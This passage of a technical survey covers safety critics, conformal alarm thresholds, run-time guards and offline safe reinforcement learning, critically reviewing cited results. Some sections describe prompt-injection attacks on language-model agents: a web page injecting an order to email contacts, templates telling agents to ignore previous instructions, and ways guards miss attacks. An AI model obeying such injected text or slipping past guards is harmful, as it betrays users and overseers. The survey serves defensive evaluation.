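The separate encoder's advantage was largest at strict limits and disappeared at 20%. Comparing the encoders at a lenient threshold would have shown little difference between them.

The 5% in the conformal guarantee is an average over all the calibration sets a team might have collected. With 99 cases, there is a 44% chance that the team's own threshold gives a miss rate above 5%, and about a 5% chance that it gives one above 9%. A team that wants to be at least 95% confident that its miss rate is no more than 5% can set its threshold at the second-lowest score instead of the fifth-lowest.

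*Calibrated Alarm Thresholds for Compact Fire and Smoke Detectors* (2026) traces this stronger kind of threshold to earlier work on classifiers. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) uses the same form of guarantee when choosing instructions for a language model that acts as a guard. The search tries many prompts on the calibration data, and one may look safe by luck, so the guarantee has to allow for this. *Certified Safety Curation* also gives a guarantee of this form, but it covers the make-up of a training set, not the resulting policy.

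### When a test finds no misses

A team may already have a threshold and want to know what a clean test result proves. If the true miss rate is $p$, the chance of seeing no misses in $n$ independent unsafe cases is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% gives the 95% upper limit:

$$p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{3}{n}.$$

No misses in 300 cases therefore gives an upper limit of about 1%. For the assistant with 100 unsafe actions a day, that could still mean one miss a day. Supporting a limit of 0.1% takes about 3,000 cases without a miss.

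The Clopper–Pearson limit extends the same reasoning to tests with some misses, and *Judge, Retrieve, or Abstain* (2026) proves that this limit is valid. One miss in 300 raises the upper limit to about 1.6%. Small tests give very weak limits. DreamGuard apparently had one miss in 27 records on SafetyDrift, which is compatible with a true miss rate as high as 16%.

These limits assume that the team finalized the component and threshold before the test. If the team tries 20 thresholds and reports one that happened to miss nothing, the calculation no longer applies. The cases must also be independent, so repeated frames of one failure count as one case.

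### Why distribution shift breaks the guarantee

Conformal calibration assumes *exchangeability*, which means the old and new cases would be just as likely in any other order. Independent draws from the same source satisfy this. After a distribution shift, the new case may be more likely than the old ones to score low, so the ranking argument fails.

For example, suppose a fifth of the unsafe actions in deployment are of a new kind that the component always passes. A threshold with a 5% miss rate on the familiar kinds then has an overall miss rate of $0.8\times5\%+0.2\times100\%=24\%$. *Decoupling Solving from Abstention* (2026) proves a general limit for a related problem, in which a language model decides whether to answer a question. The expected error rate can exceed its target by at most the *total variation distance* between the old and new data, which is the largest difference between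 the two in the probability of any event. In the example this distance is at most 0.2, so the limit is 25%, but nobody knows the distance before deployment.

Even changing the order of familiar cases can push the error rate over its limit. *Conformal Selective Acting* (2026) rearranged a set of maths questions so that the mix changed as the test went on. A standard conformal method with a 5% error limit had error rates of 5.4% and 14.6% under two of the arrangements, and it exceeded the limit in all ten runs of each.

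Attackers can cause larger shifts. In *Online Conformal Prediction Beyond Feedback* (2026), a classifier trained on ordinary prompts identified the type of risk correctly 78.5% of the time, but only 59.1% on prompts written to evade it. The filter itself also causes a shift, so Ray warns that records collected without it may not show how it will perform. Mootz and colleagues introduced a similar mismatch when they calibrated the maze filters on random actions and then used them to check a planner.

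Feng and colleagues suggest giving more weight to calibration cases from apps that are more common in deployment. Like the reweighting in the previous section, this works only for known changes that the calibration data cover. Thresholds or safety margins can also adapt during operation. For example, the filter in *When World Models Lie* (Cao and Bansal, 2026) becomes more cautious when its world model's predictions turn out wrong.

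### What recent guarantees limit

A stated limit of 5% can refer to different quantities. *Conformal Safety Monitoring for Flight Testing* (2025) limits the miss rate of a system that warns a pilot 0.25 seconds before a failure. Each monitor used 50 unsafe simulated flights, and the miss rate on 500 test trajectories was below the limit. *Hide-and-Seek in Trajectories* (2026) limits the share of successful robot runs that set off an alarm. Its calibration data contain no failures, so its guarantee doesn't cover the miss rate. The guarantee also doesn't cover tasks the robot has never attempted, because they can't be in the calibration data.

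Feng and colleagues' guarantee limits the share of all proposed actions that are both harmful and executed. When harm is rare, this is much weaker than a limit on the miss rate. If the assistant in the earlier example carried out all 100 unsafe actions, they would make up only 0.01% of its million actions, so it would meet a 1% limit without any guard. On their 150 harmful test tasks, the phone agent's harm rate without a guard was 3.58%, already below the 5% limit they used when testing the guard's parts.

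They also say a 1% limit ensures that no more than 1% of autonomous actions are harmful. That doesn't follow, because the calculation also counts actions the guard stopped. If the agent carries out only a fifth of the actions it proposes, harm in 1% of proposed actions can mean harm in 5% of those carried out.

An average error rate over different kinds of action can hide failures in the most dangerous kind. *Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) studies attacks that change one part of a tool call, such as the recipient of a payment. These "target" fields made up about 12% of all fields in the paper's data, so a 1% limit on the error rate over all fields could allow an error rate of about 8% in the target fields. On one benchmark, a method with a 10% overall limit had an overall error rate of 2.9% but let through every attacked target field.

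The researchers' solution is to set a separate threshold for each type of field. With a 1% limit on target fields, this kept errors between 0.0% and 0.3% across six language models, but the agents' usefulness scores were only 9.4–14.9%. These results are optimistic because the detector in that test could read the same attacker's text that the researchers used to define an error.

Separate thresholds also need enough examples of each type. For passwords and other credentials, Rahman and colleagues had at most 22 calibration fields per split. The smallest miss-rate limit they could guarantee averaged between 6.7% and 63.6%, depending on the model. They could not guarantee 1% for credentials alone, so they had to pool them with other high-risk fields.

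## Checking and replacing actions at run time

A threshold only separates the actions that may go ahead from those that may not. When an action scores too high, the system still has to do something, and a bad choice can waste a correct warning. A delivery robot that correctly predicts a collision ahead can cause another by stopping dead in front of the trolley behind it. Engineers have six main options:

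| Response | When it suits | How it fails |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the action and sample another | The policy often proposes something safe as well | Every sample is unsafe, or nearly the same |
| Move to the nearest safe action | The controls are continuous and a small change is enough | The model misjudges what the change will do |
| Hand over to a recovery policy | Escaping takes several coordinated moves | It takes over too late, or so often that the task never gets done |
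| Stop | Doing nothing is safe | The machine is moving fast, or the task is half finished |
| Ask a person | The action can wait | The warning comes too late, or the person approves without reading |
| Return the action with reasons | The agent can plan again in the light of the reasons | The agent carries on regardless, or rewrites the plan until the guard misses the danger |

SQRL's masking belongs in the first row. Resampling is easy to add because the task policy supplies the alternatives, but it can fail when that policy rarely proposes safe actions. If only 2% of its proposals in some state are safe, ten samples will all be unsafe 82% of the time, and 100 samples will all be unsafe 13% of the time. A language-model agent that has read an injected instruction may propose the same harmful call in every sample, because the instruction is still in its context.

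### The safety layer

Replacing an unsafe action with the nearest safe one avoids this dependence on the policy's proposals. Dalal and colleagues introduced the pre-trained safety layer to correct continuous controls, such as the settings of a cooling plant, with very little computation.

Let $c(s)$ be a measured quantity, such as a temperature, that has to stay at or below a limit $C$. The layer predicts the quantity after the next action $a$ as

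$$c(s')\approx c(s)+g(s)^\top a .$$

Here $g(s)$ is a list of sensitivities, one for each control, and a neural network computes it from the current state. The prediction is linear in the action, although the sensitivities can vary from state to state in complicated ways. Dalal and colleagues trained the network on their 1,000 random-action episodes per task by minimising the squared error

$$\sum_{(s,a,s')}\big(c(s')-c(s)-g(s)^\top a\big)^2 .$$

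A network with only ten hidden units was enough for every task.

At run time, the policy proposes an action $\mu$, and the layer looks for the closest action that keeps the predicted quantity within the limit:

$$\min_a\ \tfrac12\lVert a-\mu\rVert^2\quad\text{subject to}\quad c(s)+g(s)^\top a\le C .$$

Because the model is linear, the answer is a short formula:

$$\lambda=\max\left\{0,\ \frac{c(s)+g(s)^\top\mu-C}{g(s)^\top g(s)}\right\},\qquad a^*=\mu-\lambda\,g(s).$$

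The numerator is the amount by which the proposed action would exceed the limit. If it is negative, $\lambda$ is zero and the action passes unchanged.

Suppose the temperature is 24, the limit is 25, the sensitivities are $(2,1)$ and the policy proposes $(1,0.5)$. The predicted temperature is $24+2+0.5=26.5$, which is 1.5 too high. Dividing by $2^2+1^2=5$ gives $\lambda=0.3$, so the corrected action is

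$$(1,\,0.5)-0.3\times(2,\,1)=(0.4,\,0.2),$$

and the predicted temperature is exactly 25.

The correction always puts the predicted temperature exactly on the limit, so any underestimate of the sensitivities leads to a violation. If the true sensitivities are 50% larger, at $(3,1.5)$, the corrected action produces a temperature of 25.5, still much better than the 27.75 that the original action would have caused. Adding a margin by setting the layer's limit at 24.5 also helps, since the corrected action would then be $(0.2,0.1)$ and the true temperature 24.75.

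The formula also assumes that at most one limit matters at a time. Suppose a second limit, on pressure, requires the first control to stay at 0.7 or above. The proposed action meets that requirement, so the formula corrects only the temperature and returns $(0.4,0.2)$, which breaks the pressure limit. A more general solver would find $(0.7,-0.4)$, which satisfies both limits. Dalal and colleagues argue that the assumption is reasonable for an agent avoiding obstacles, since usually only one obstacle is closest. The assumption is harder to defend for a plant with many linked limits.

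The model also simplifies by omitting any term for changes that happen whatever the agent does. If a spaceship's engines are off, the model predicts a constant distance to the wall, even if the ship is drifting towards it. The researchers allowed for inertia by starting corrections slightly before the real limit, at 5% of the corridor's width in one task.

They tested the layer on four simulated tasks: moving a ball towards a target in one and three dimensions, and steering a spaceship through a corridor and around a diamond-shaped arena. Over ten training runs per task, the agent with the safety layer never crossed a boundary. They also tried penalising the agent for getting close to the boundary instead, starting the penalty at six different distances. A significant share of episodes ended in a violation at every distance.

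The layer also made learning faster. In the spaceship tasks, only the agent with the layer learned to reach the target, because the others kept hitting walls and starting again before they found the reward. These results are strong evidence that a simple model can prevent violations when the danger is a nearby boundary and one or two corrections are enough. But the layer was trained and tested in the same simulated physics, so the tests didn't include an error like the one in the temperature example.

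The researchers also tried generating training data by choosing one random action per episode and repeating it. This made the model's predictions more accurate but the safety layer less effective. Repeating an action produces smooth, predictable data with less variety, so low prediction error was a poor guide to how well the layer would correct actions.

### Recovery RL

A small correction is no help to a robot whose gripper is wedged between two blocks, since it may need to open, back out and approach again. Thananjeyan, Balakrishna and colleagues (2020), in *Recovery RL*, gave this job to a separate recovery policy. Their method works as follows:

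1. The researchers stage failures. In navigation tasks, they started the agent in various places and steered it into the nearest obstacle. In a task where an arm had to pull out a red block without toppling any others, they guided the gripper to the block and added noise once it was close.
2. They use these records to train a safety critic, with the same recursion as SQRL, and a recovery policy that tries to lower the critic's risk score. One version of the recovery policy chooses an action directly. The other plans several steps ahead with a learned model of the dynamics.
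3. During the task, the critic scores each action that the task policy proposes. If the score is above the threshold, the recovery policy acts instead.
4. The system relabels the records from which the task policy learns, and all the parts keep training.

Relabelling lets a policy learn from its proposals even when the system replaces them. In the earlier example, the task policy proposes going forward from place B, but the recovery policy sends the robot back to A. If the system recorded only "back", the task policy would learn nothing about its own proposal and might keep making it. Recovery RL therefore records for the task policy that "forward" led to A, so the policy learns that proposing "forward" at B only returns the robot to A. The critic's records contain the action the robot really took, because otherwise the critic would learn that going forward is safe.

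Zhang and colleagues say Recovery RL measures the risk of the task policy. But Thananjeyan and colleagues, who introduced Recovery RL, define the risk for the combined behaviour of the task and recovery policies, so the estimate should already account for later takeovers by the recovery policy.

The Recovery RL paper measures performance as the number of task successes divided by the number of violations, after adding 1 to each to avoid dividing by zero. Across six simulated tasks, Recovery RL's ratio was 2 to 20 times that of the next best method. On a real surgical robot that had to avoid obstacles using camera images, it was 3 times as high. Nearly all the competing safety methods used the same pre-trained critic, so the simulated results are good evidence that separating the two policies helps. The robot result is weaker evidence because the experiment included only two competitors and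 three runs of each method.

The ratio can also favor an agent that does less. An agent with 100 successes and 10 violations scores $101/11\approx9.2$, while one with 10 successes and no violations scores 11, so successes and violations should also be compared separately. In most of the simulated tasks, Recovery RL succeeded about as often as the next best method or more often, so its advantage didn't come from doing less.

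The results most relevant to a component trained offline come from removing parts of the method in the block task. Performance fell sharply without pre-training on the staged failures. It fell much less when the critic and recovery policy were pre-trained but not updated during the task. Without relabelling, the agent rarely completed the task.

For the block task, the researchers normally used 20,000 recorded steps, of which 363 were failed states. Performance was still good with 1,000 steps but dropped significantly with fewer. If the 1,000-step set had the same proportion of failed states, it contained only about 18. This is encouraging for teams that have to stage failures by hand, but the result comes from one task, and the staged failures closely resembled those the agent was likely to cause.

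Thananjeyan and colleagues also checked whether the recovery policy was already in control when violations happened. In the block task, it was in control for at least 95% of them. When a second arm moved through the workspace, this fell to between 27% and 55%, depending on the version. On the surgical robot, the recovery policy was in control for none of the violations, so the critic had failed to trigger a takeover before any of them.

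These results suggest different fixes for the two tasks. In the block task, the critic detected the danger, but the recovery policy couldn't escape it, perhaps because the critic detected it too late. On the surgical robot, the critic never activated the recovery policy, so improving that policy would have helped very little.

### Graded responses around a frozen policy

Relabelling only helps a task policy that can still learn. A company that buys a robot controller may be unable to retrain it, and a frozen policy can propose the same unsafe action after every takeover. Chen and Nan (2026), in *Closed-loop Real-time Safety Critic as Guardrail in Robotics*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology, designed a guardrail for this case. It handles each proposed action in one of three ways:

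- It accepts the action if the robot isn't heading towards the nearest obstacle, or if the critic finds little risk.
- It corrects the action if the robot is heading towards an obstacle and the critic finds a developing danger, or if the critic's two networks disagree. It samples similar actions, refines the best ones and uses the result only if the estimated collision risk falls by a set margin.
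- It hands over to a recovery policy if the robot is heading towards a very close obstacle and the collision risk is high.

The recovery policy adds a limited correction to the proposed action, so the robot keeps some of its original direction. Chen and Nan pre-trained the critic on a mixture of normal, random, obstacle-avoiding and deliberately colliding runs. The critic and the recovery policy then kept learning during further training with the guardrail in place.

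They compared the guardrail with Recovery RL in two simulated mazes and in a task where an arm moves an object past a wall. Each cell gives the share of episodes with a collision, followed by the share in which the robot completed the task:

| Task | No guardrail | Recovery RL | Graded guardrail |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium maze | 58.7%, 94.0% | 40.7%, 92.0% | 29.0%, 94.3% |
| Large maze | 65.3%, 82.0% | 69.0%, 77.0% | 41.3%, 81.3% |
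| Wall task, Recovery RL threshold 0.5 | 94.0%, 90.0% | 6.0%, 0.0% | 13.3%, 95.3% |
| Wall task, Recovery RL threshold 0.8 | 94.0%, 90.0% | 97.3%, 92.0% | 13.3%, 95.3% |

In the large maze, Recovery RL was worse than no guardrail. In the wall task, it either stopped the arm from ever finishing the task or let it touch the wall in almost every episode. This is a harsh test of Recovery RL, because the task policy came from the same pre-trained source as the guardrail's and apparently couldn't learn from relabelled actions. The threshold of 0.8 was also the best in a search on components trained at 0.5. The results are better evidence against attaching a single takeover switch to a finished policy than against Recovery RL as its designers used it.

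Small corrections and takeovers each helped on their own. In a separate run of the medium maze, corrections alone reduced the collision rate from 62% to 46%, takeovers alone to 42%, and both together to 31%. In the large maze, corrections alone did better than takeovers alone, probably because the longer corridors gave the guardrail more time to act early. In the wall task, adding corrections reduced recovery actions from 12.6 to 10.8 per episode.

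A much simpler planner did surprisingly well. It simulates short movements and scores them by progress and distance from obstacles, without a learned critic. It collided in more episodes than the guardrail, 39.0% compared with 29.0% in the medium maze and 50.3% compared with 41.3% in the large one. But it averaged about the same number of collisions per episode in the medium maze (3.9 compared with 4.0) and clearly fewer in the large one (7.6 compared with 10.6). Where a robot can measure the distance to every obstacle, engineers should check that a learned component beats a simple planner like this before they rely on it.

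The thesis includes a modest test of new situations. With an extra wall absent from training, the guardrail reduced the collision rate in the large maze from 70% to 44%. When the researchers forced the robot towards danger for five steps, the guardrail reduced the rate only from 78% to 66%. The guardrail receives the current distance and direction of the nearest obstacle, so its input for a new wall is much like its input for an old one, but that wouldn't help with a glass door that the sensors miss.

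The largest reported improvement was in a task where a robot arm reaches past an obstacle, where the collision rate fell from 70% to zero over 100 episodes. This result needs some caution because the thesis counts any distance of 2 cm or less as a collision, yet reports an average minimum clearance of 1.3 cm with the guardrail on. The zero collision rate and the 1.3 cm clearance can both be correct only if they use different measures of distance. All the experiments ran in simulation with fixed obstacles, and the results for both arms came from a single training run each.

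Interventions also affect what a critic learns if it keeps updating. Suppose a robot approaches a door too fast and the guardrail steers it away. The record contains a dangerous situation followed by a safe outcome. After many such records, the critic may underestimate the danger, and the guardrail will then intervene less. Chen and Nan point out this risk, and they mix some of the original offline records into every update so that the critic doesn't forget collisions. This should slow the effect.

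### When no action is judged safe

A system needs a rule for the case where every available action fails the check. Suppose the temperature in the earlier example has already reached 26 and neither control can go below zero. The formula returns $(-0.4,-0.2)$, which the equipment can't carry out. Setting both controls to zero is the best available choice, but the predicted temperature stays at 26. Dalal and colleagues exclude this case from their derivation by assuming that some action meets the limit. In the industrial systems they consider, a slower and more conservative controller takes over near the limit and runs until the plant is well away from it.

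SQRL takes the action with the lowest risk score instead. That makes sense if the danger is real and the critic ranks the actions correctly. But the scores may all be high because the situation is unfamiliar, in which case the ranking may also be wrong. Chen and Nan's rule is more permissive. If no small correction lowers the risk enough, the robot carries out the original action. This avoids pointless changes after a false alarm, but if the danger is real, the robot still carries out an action that the critic has flagged.

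Stopping is often the best default if the stopped state is safe. A robot on a hospital ward can usually halt safely, but a car in the fast lane can't. Software can have the same problem. If a guard stops an agent after it has deleted the old backup but before it has written the new one, the user may be worse off than if the agent had finished. Engineers therefore have to check where the agent can safely stop, as well as which actions are safe.

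Thananjeyan and colleagues suggest calling a person when a good recovery policy is hard to learn. The warning then has to come early enough for the person to act, and the system has to stay safe while it waits. A person needed 0.8 seconds per observation in Pong, and even that is too long if a block is already tipping over. Payments, emails and file deletions are much better suited to human approval because they can usually wait for minutes.

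### Sending a plan back with reasons

A guard can also explain a problem to a language-model agent, which can read the explanation and change its plan. Suppose a user asks an agent to summarise a web page that contains an injected instruction to email the user's contacts. Blocking the whole task prevents the emails but leaves the user without a summary. A better guard would tell the agent to ignore the injected instruction and finish the summary.

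Sun, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Risk Classification to Action Plan Remediation*, built a system called TRIAD that does this. Before each tool call, a guard model reads the request, the history, the planned action and the list of tools. It then explains any problem and returns one of three decisions:

- *Proceed* lets the call run.
- *Update* gives the explanation to the agent, which writes a new plan for the guard to check.
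- *Refuse* ends the task without running the call, because the request itself is harmful.

If the guard still hasn't approved a plan after three checks, the program ends the task without running the call.

The researchers trained the guard, Tri-Guard, from a 9-billion-parameter language model. They collected 5,288 tasks, had agents carry them out, and labelled the records by which tools the agents called. GPT-5.4 wrote the explanations, and the researchers discarded any whose decision disagreed with the label. They labelled a record "update" when the agent followed an injected instruction, because the user's own request was still legitimate.

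They tested the guard on Agent Security Bench (ASB) with 2,040 combinations of a user task and an attacker's instruction. The instruction appeared either in the user's message or in a tool's reply. This table gives averages over four agents, including Gemini 2.5 Pro and GPT-5.1:

| Measure | No guard | TRIAD, guard before training | TRIAD, Tri-Guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attack in user's message: attacks that succeeded | 79.9% | 5.6% | 13.0% |
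| Attack in user's message: user tasks completed | 15.4% | 26.3% | 64.5% |
| Attack in tool's reply: attacks that succeeded | 69.0% | 5.4% | 7.8% |
| Attack in tool's reply: user tasks completed | 41.5% | 26.5% | 72.7% |

Tri-Guard made the agents far more useful under attack, but it let through more attacks than the same language model before training. For attacks in the user's message, the success rate more than doubled. There were about 150 extra successful attacks in 2,040 attempts and about 780 extra completed tasks, or roughly five extra tasks for each extra successful attack. For attacks in a tool's reply, which the researchers consider more realistic, the ratio was about 19 to one. Whether this is worthwhile depends on how much harm a successful attack could do. Either ratio might be acceptable for an assistant that only drafts text, but five to one probably isn't for an assistant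 that can transfer money.

Adding a revision step to an existing guard wasn't enough, because the guard also has to recognise when a plan is worth revising. The researchers put ToolSafe's guard, TS-Guard, into the same loop with Qwen3-32B as the agent. TS-Guard kept successful attacks below 10%, but the agent refused in about nine out of ten cases and completed at most 1.3% of the user tasks.

The benefit was smaller for an agent that already resisted attacks fairly well. When tool replies contained hidden instructions, GPT-5.1 completed 70.4% of its tasks without a guard and 72.8% with TRIAD. The share of successful attacks still fell from 27.4% to 11.4%.

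Revision takes extra time because the agent has to write a new plan and the guard has to check it. Of 1,885 requests for an update, 93% led to a decision to proceed or refuse at the next check, and only 2.5% reached the limit. Each revision also gives an unsafe plan another chance to pass.

The injected text also stays in the agent's context, so a new plan can follow it again. Both attack templates in the main tests contained a blunt instruction to ignore previous instructions. A subtler instruction might mislead both the guard and the agent, and Sun and colleagues leave unfamiliar attacks to future work. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the content of an explanation. Making the agent stop and plan again may help by itself, as Zhao and colleagues' results with corrupted forecasts suggested.

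Many unsafe actions don't involve an attacker. In *OSGuard*, Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan (2026) studied ordinary computer tasks where the obvious shortcut does damage, for example by overwriting a file or giving too many people access to it. They adapted 45 tasks so that the user's instruction stayed harmless and there was always a safe way to finish. They built a separate set of 324 single actions, which people labelled as allowed, unrelated to the task or unsafe.

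The best guard classified 79.9% of individual actions correctly, but it hardly improved the agent's results on full tasks. Without a guard, the agent completed 28 of 45 tasks safely (62.2%) and 17 unsafely (37.8%). With the guard, unsafe completions fell to 15 (33.3%), and safe completions stayed at 28. The guard may have stopped two harmful runs, but overall it didn't help the agent find a safe way to complete the tasks.

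The two tests also contained different kinds of unsafe action. Of the 128 unsafe examples in the single-action set, 107 came from a model that proposed a new, often deliberately unsafe task partway through an ordinary run. The other 21 came from runs in which an agent carried out the adapted tasks, where an unsafe action can look like normal progress. Mohammadmirzaei and Flanigan found that guards were substantially less accurate on actions from those runs.

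## Training the whole policy offline under a learned cost limit

A run-time check only helps after the agent has proposed something unsafe. Engineers can also use the cost estimate before deployment, to train the policy itself from fixed data so that it seldom proposes unsafe actions. Researchers call this offline safe reinforcement learning, and one example is FASP, the method that penalises unfamiliar actions twice.

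### Putting a price on cost

The constrained problem asks for the highest expected reward $J_r$ with an expected cost $J_c$ of at most $d$. Many methods turn it into a single objective, the *Lagrangian*:

$$\min_{\lambda\ge0}\ \max_{\pi}\ J_r(\pi)-\lambda\big(J_c(\pi)-d\big).$$

The multiplier $\lambda$ is a price per unit of cost. At a fixed price, an ordinary learning algorithm can train the policy on the reward $r-\lambda c$. The price then changes according to how the policy did:

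$$\lambda\leftarrow\max\{0,\ \lambda+\eta\,(J_c(\pi)-d)\},$$

where $\eta$ is a step size. The price rises while the policy is over the limit and falls while it is under.

Suppose again that one policy earns a reward of 90 at a cost of 12, another earns 70 at a cost of 5, and the limit is 8. With a penalty of 2 per unit of cost, the first policy scores higher (66 against 60), and with a penalty of 3 the second does (55 against 54). They tie at about 2.86. With $\eta=0.1$, the penalty rises by 0.4 whenever the first policy is in use and falls by 0.3 whenever the second is, so training keeps switching between them. Using the first policy in three of every seven episodes gives an average cost of exactly 8 and an average reward of 78.6, but each of those three episodes exceeds the limit, with a cost of 12.

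Offline training adds another difficulty because each update needs the cost of the current policy, and nobody can run that policy to measure it. *Online Optimization for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Chemingui, Deshwal and colleagues, 2025) warns that estimating this cost from the log is unstable and that the errors can build up across updates.

### The DSRL benchmark

Researchers compare most recent methods on DSRL (Datasets for Safe Reinforcement Learning), introduced in *Datasets and Benchmarks for Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023). Each record contains a state, an action, the next state, the reward, the cost and two markers for the end of an episode.

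DSRL has 38 tasks from three simulators. According to *Offline Safe Reinforcement Learning Using Trajectory Classification* (2024), 16 are navigation tasks from Safety Gymnasium, such as reaching a goal without touching hazards, and five are Safety Gymnasium tasks in which a robot must run without exceeding a speed limit. Eight come from Bullet Safety Gym, where a ball, car, drone or four-legged "ant" runs between boundaries or circles inside a safe area. The other nine are driving tasks in MetaDrive.

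Researchers report two numbers for each task:

$$R=\frac{R_\pi-R_{\min}}{R_{\max}-R_{\min}},\qquad C=\frac{C_\pi}{d}.$$

$R_\pi$ and $C_\pi$ are the policy's average total reward and cost per episode, and $R_{\min}$ and $R_{\max}$ are usually the lowest and highest rewards in the dataset. A policy counts as safe if $C$ is at most 1, but because this limits only an average, the policy can still cause rare disasters.

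The limit $d$ also varies between papers. *Latent Safety-Constrained Policy Approach for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2024), which introduced the LSPC method, gives the standard limits as 10, 20 and 40 for two of the simulators and 20, 40 and 80 for Safety Gymnasium. Some newer papers use 5 and 10. A policy with an average cost of 15 counts as safe under a limit of 20 but has three times the cost allowed under a limit of 5.

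DSRL runs its test episodes in the same simulator that produced the log. It therefore tests whether a policy can improve on the logged behaviour without exceeding the cost limit, but not whether the policy could handle changed conditions, such as a more slippery floor.

### Penalising costly or unfamiliar actions

Chemingui and colleagues' method, O3SRL, chooses among a few fixed multipliers instead of computing a new one from an estimated cost. It trains the policy for ten updates with one multiplier, then raises the probability of choosing multipliers that give the policy a low combined score, since those penalise its current behaviour most.

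They also trained policies with each multiplier held constant. This table shows the results for a drone flying in a circle, with reward $R$ followed by cost $C$:

| Cost limit | Multiplier 0 | Low | Middle | High | Multiplier 5 | O3SRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.90, 18.18 | 0.86, 16.52 | 0.55, 2.47 | 0.47, 0.00 | 0.39, 0.00 | 0.49, 0.23 |
| 40 | 0.90, 2.27 | 0.87, 2.21 | 0.82, 1.88 | 0.52, 0.08 | 0.42, 0.00 | 0.65, 0.85 |

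O3SRL did barely better than the best fixed multiplier at the strict limit. At the looser limit, every fixed multiplier either exceeded the limit or left most of it unused, while O3SRL found a useful policy between those extremes.

O3SRL still depends on a cap on its multiplier, which is hard to choose offline. Lowering the cap from 5 to 2 increased the number of tasks on which the policy broke the limit from none to five of eight. The researchers could see this because they had a simulator, but a hospital with only a log would have to guess the cap. The convergence proof also covers a mixture of all the policies produced during training, whereas the tested version keeps only the last one.

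An older method, CPQ, treats unfamiliar actions as unsafe and learns its reward estimates only from safe steps. This can make a policy useless. *Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning using Behavior Regularisation and Latent Feasibility Guidance* (Keswani, Kumar and colleagues, 2026) reports tests in which CPQ met the cost limit on all nine driving tasks but earned less reward than the worst episode in each log.

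### Separating states that can still be saved

Keswani and colleagues avoid a trade-off between reward and cost by giving the agent only one aim in each state. Their method, FOCAL, first trains a critic to estimate the worst violation that will follow if the agent acts as safely as the log allows. Like the dead-end critic of Zhang and colleagues, this critic uses expectile regression. Its score $Q_h$ is positive if a violation is unavoidable.

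The policy then learns from each logged action $a$ by producing a similar action $\hat a$ and minimising

$$\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2-\lambda_r Q_r(s,\hat a)\quad\text{or}\quad\lVert a-\hat a\rVert^2+\lambda_h Q_h(s,\hat a).$$

The left-hand loss applies where safety is still possible and favours actions with a high estimated reward $Q_r$. The right-hand loss applies where a violation is already unavoidable and favours actions that make it less severe. In both, the squared distance keeps the policy's actions close to those in the log. For the car that needs 10 m to stop, FOCAL would favour high reward at 14 m from the wall and only a less severe violation at 8 m.

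An earlier method, FISOR, separates states in the same way but trains the policy by copying logged actions, each weighted by $e^{A/\tau}$, where $A$ is the action's estimated advantage over the usual one. These weights magnify errors in $A$. With $\tau=0.5$, overestimating $A$ by 1 multiplies the weight by about 7, and overestimating it by 2 multiplies the weight by about 55. When Keswani and colleagues put such weights into FOCAL, the policy went over its cost limit at several points during training on both tasks they tried, while the original version stayed under the limit.

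### Asking a sequence model for a low cost

The Constrained Decision Transformer (CDT) predicts the next action from recent states and actions, a target reward and a target cost. It learns from logged runs labelled with their total reward and cost. In principle, an operator can tighten the limit after training by lowering the target cost.

The cost target given to CDT may have little effect in practice. *Certified Safety Curation* reports that on eight navigation tasks, CDT exceeded the cost limit at every target tried, even when the target was a fifth of the limit, and that its actual cost barely changed with the target. One likely reason is that the log contains no runs that combine the high reward and very low cost CDT was asked for.

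Two newer methods also let the limit change after training. CAPS switches between several trained policies, and CCAC gives the limit to the policy and its critics as an input. Chemingui and colleagues found that, on eight Bullet tasks with a limit of 5, CAPS exceeded the limit on two, CCAC on four and CDT on six.

### Ranking safety above reward

*LexiSafe* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) trains one network first to reduce cost, then to increase reward among policies within the limit. With a single cost, ranking cost before reward defines the same best policy as the constrained problem, so the difference is in the training procedure.

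The ranking is also less strict than it sounds. The reward phase keeps a Lagrangian multiplier to preserve the network's safety training. Yang and colleagues suggest setting this multiplier from the cost in a random batch of the log. But that cost comes from the old policy that produced the log, so it won't fall as the new policy becomes safer.

The ranking is more useful with several costs. In a driving task, Yang and colleagues ranked avoiding crashes above avoiding speeding, and both above reward. The crash cost fell below its limit first, then the speeding cost, and the reward rose only after that. When they swapped the ranking of the two costs, the speeding cost fell below its limit before the crash cost. A simple weighted sum did not reliably meet the limits, even when they raised the weight on crashes to 5,000.

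LexiSafe comes with a bound on cost:

$$J_c\le d+O\!\left(\frac{c_m}{(1-\gamma)^2}\sqrt{\frac{K\,(pL\log p+\log(1/\varrho))}{n}}\right).$$

Here $n$ is the number of records, $c_m$ the highest cost of one step, $p$ and $L$ the number of weights and layers in the network, and $\varrho$ the chance that the bound fails. $K$ limits how much more often the new policy visits any state and action than the old one did, so the bound gives no guarantee if the new policy does something that isn't in the log.

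The bound is loose even with good coverage. At the discount of 0.995 used in the experiments, $1/(1-\gamma)^2$ is 40,000. With a million records and a network of 20,000 weights, the extra term comes to tens of thousands without counting any unstated constant, but the discounted cost can't exceed 200 if the cost per step is at most 1. The bound also applies to the policy at the end of the cost phase, but the reward phase then changes that policy.

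### How the methods compare

FOCAL, O3SRL and LexiSafe share 12 test tasks, five with speed limits and seven from Bullet Safety Gym. The last two columns average the published results over these 12:

| Method | Tasks tested | Tasks over the limit | Cost limit | Reward $R$ | Cost $C$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FOCAL | 26 | 0 | 5 or 10 | 0.60 | 0.10 |
| O3SRL | 15 | 1 | 5 or 10 | 0.54 | 0.07 |
| LexiSafe | 12 | 0 | Standard, 10 to 80 | 0.69 | 0.56 |
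| FISOR, tested by Keswani and colleagues | 26 | 0 | 5 or 10 | 0.44 | 0.15 |
| FISOR, tested by Chemingui and colleagues | 15 | 5 | 5 or 10 | 0.42 | 0.40 |

Older methods did much worse. In Keswani and colleagues' tests, policies trained to imitate the whole log exceeded the cost limit on all 26 tasks, and BCQ-Lag, a Lagrangian method, exceeded it on 25.

LexiSafe's higher reward is hard to compare with the other methods' rewards because its limits were looser. Its 12 tasks are also relatively easy, because its main comparison leaves out navigation and driving tasks. LSPC broke the limit on 11 of Keswani and colleagues' 26 tasks, and ten of those 11 involved navigation or driving.

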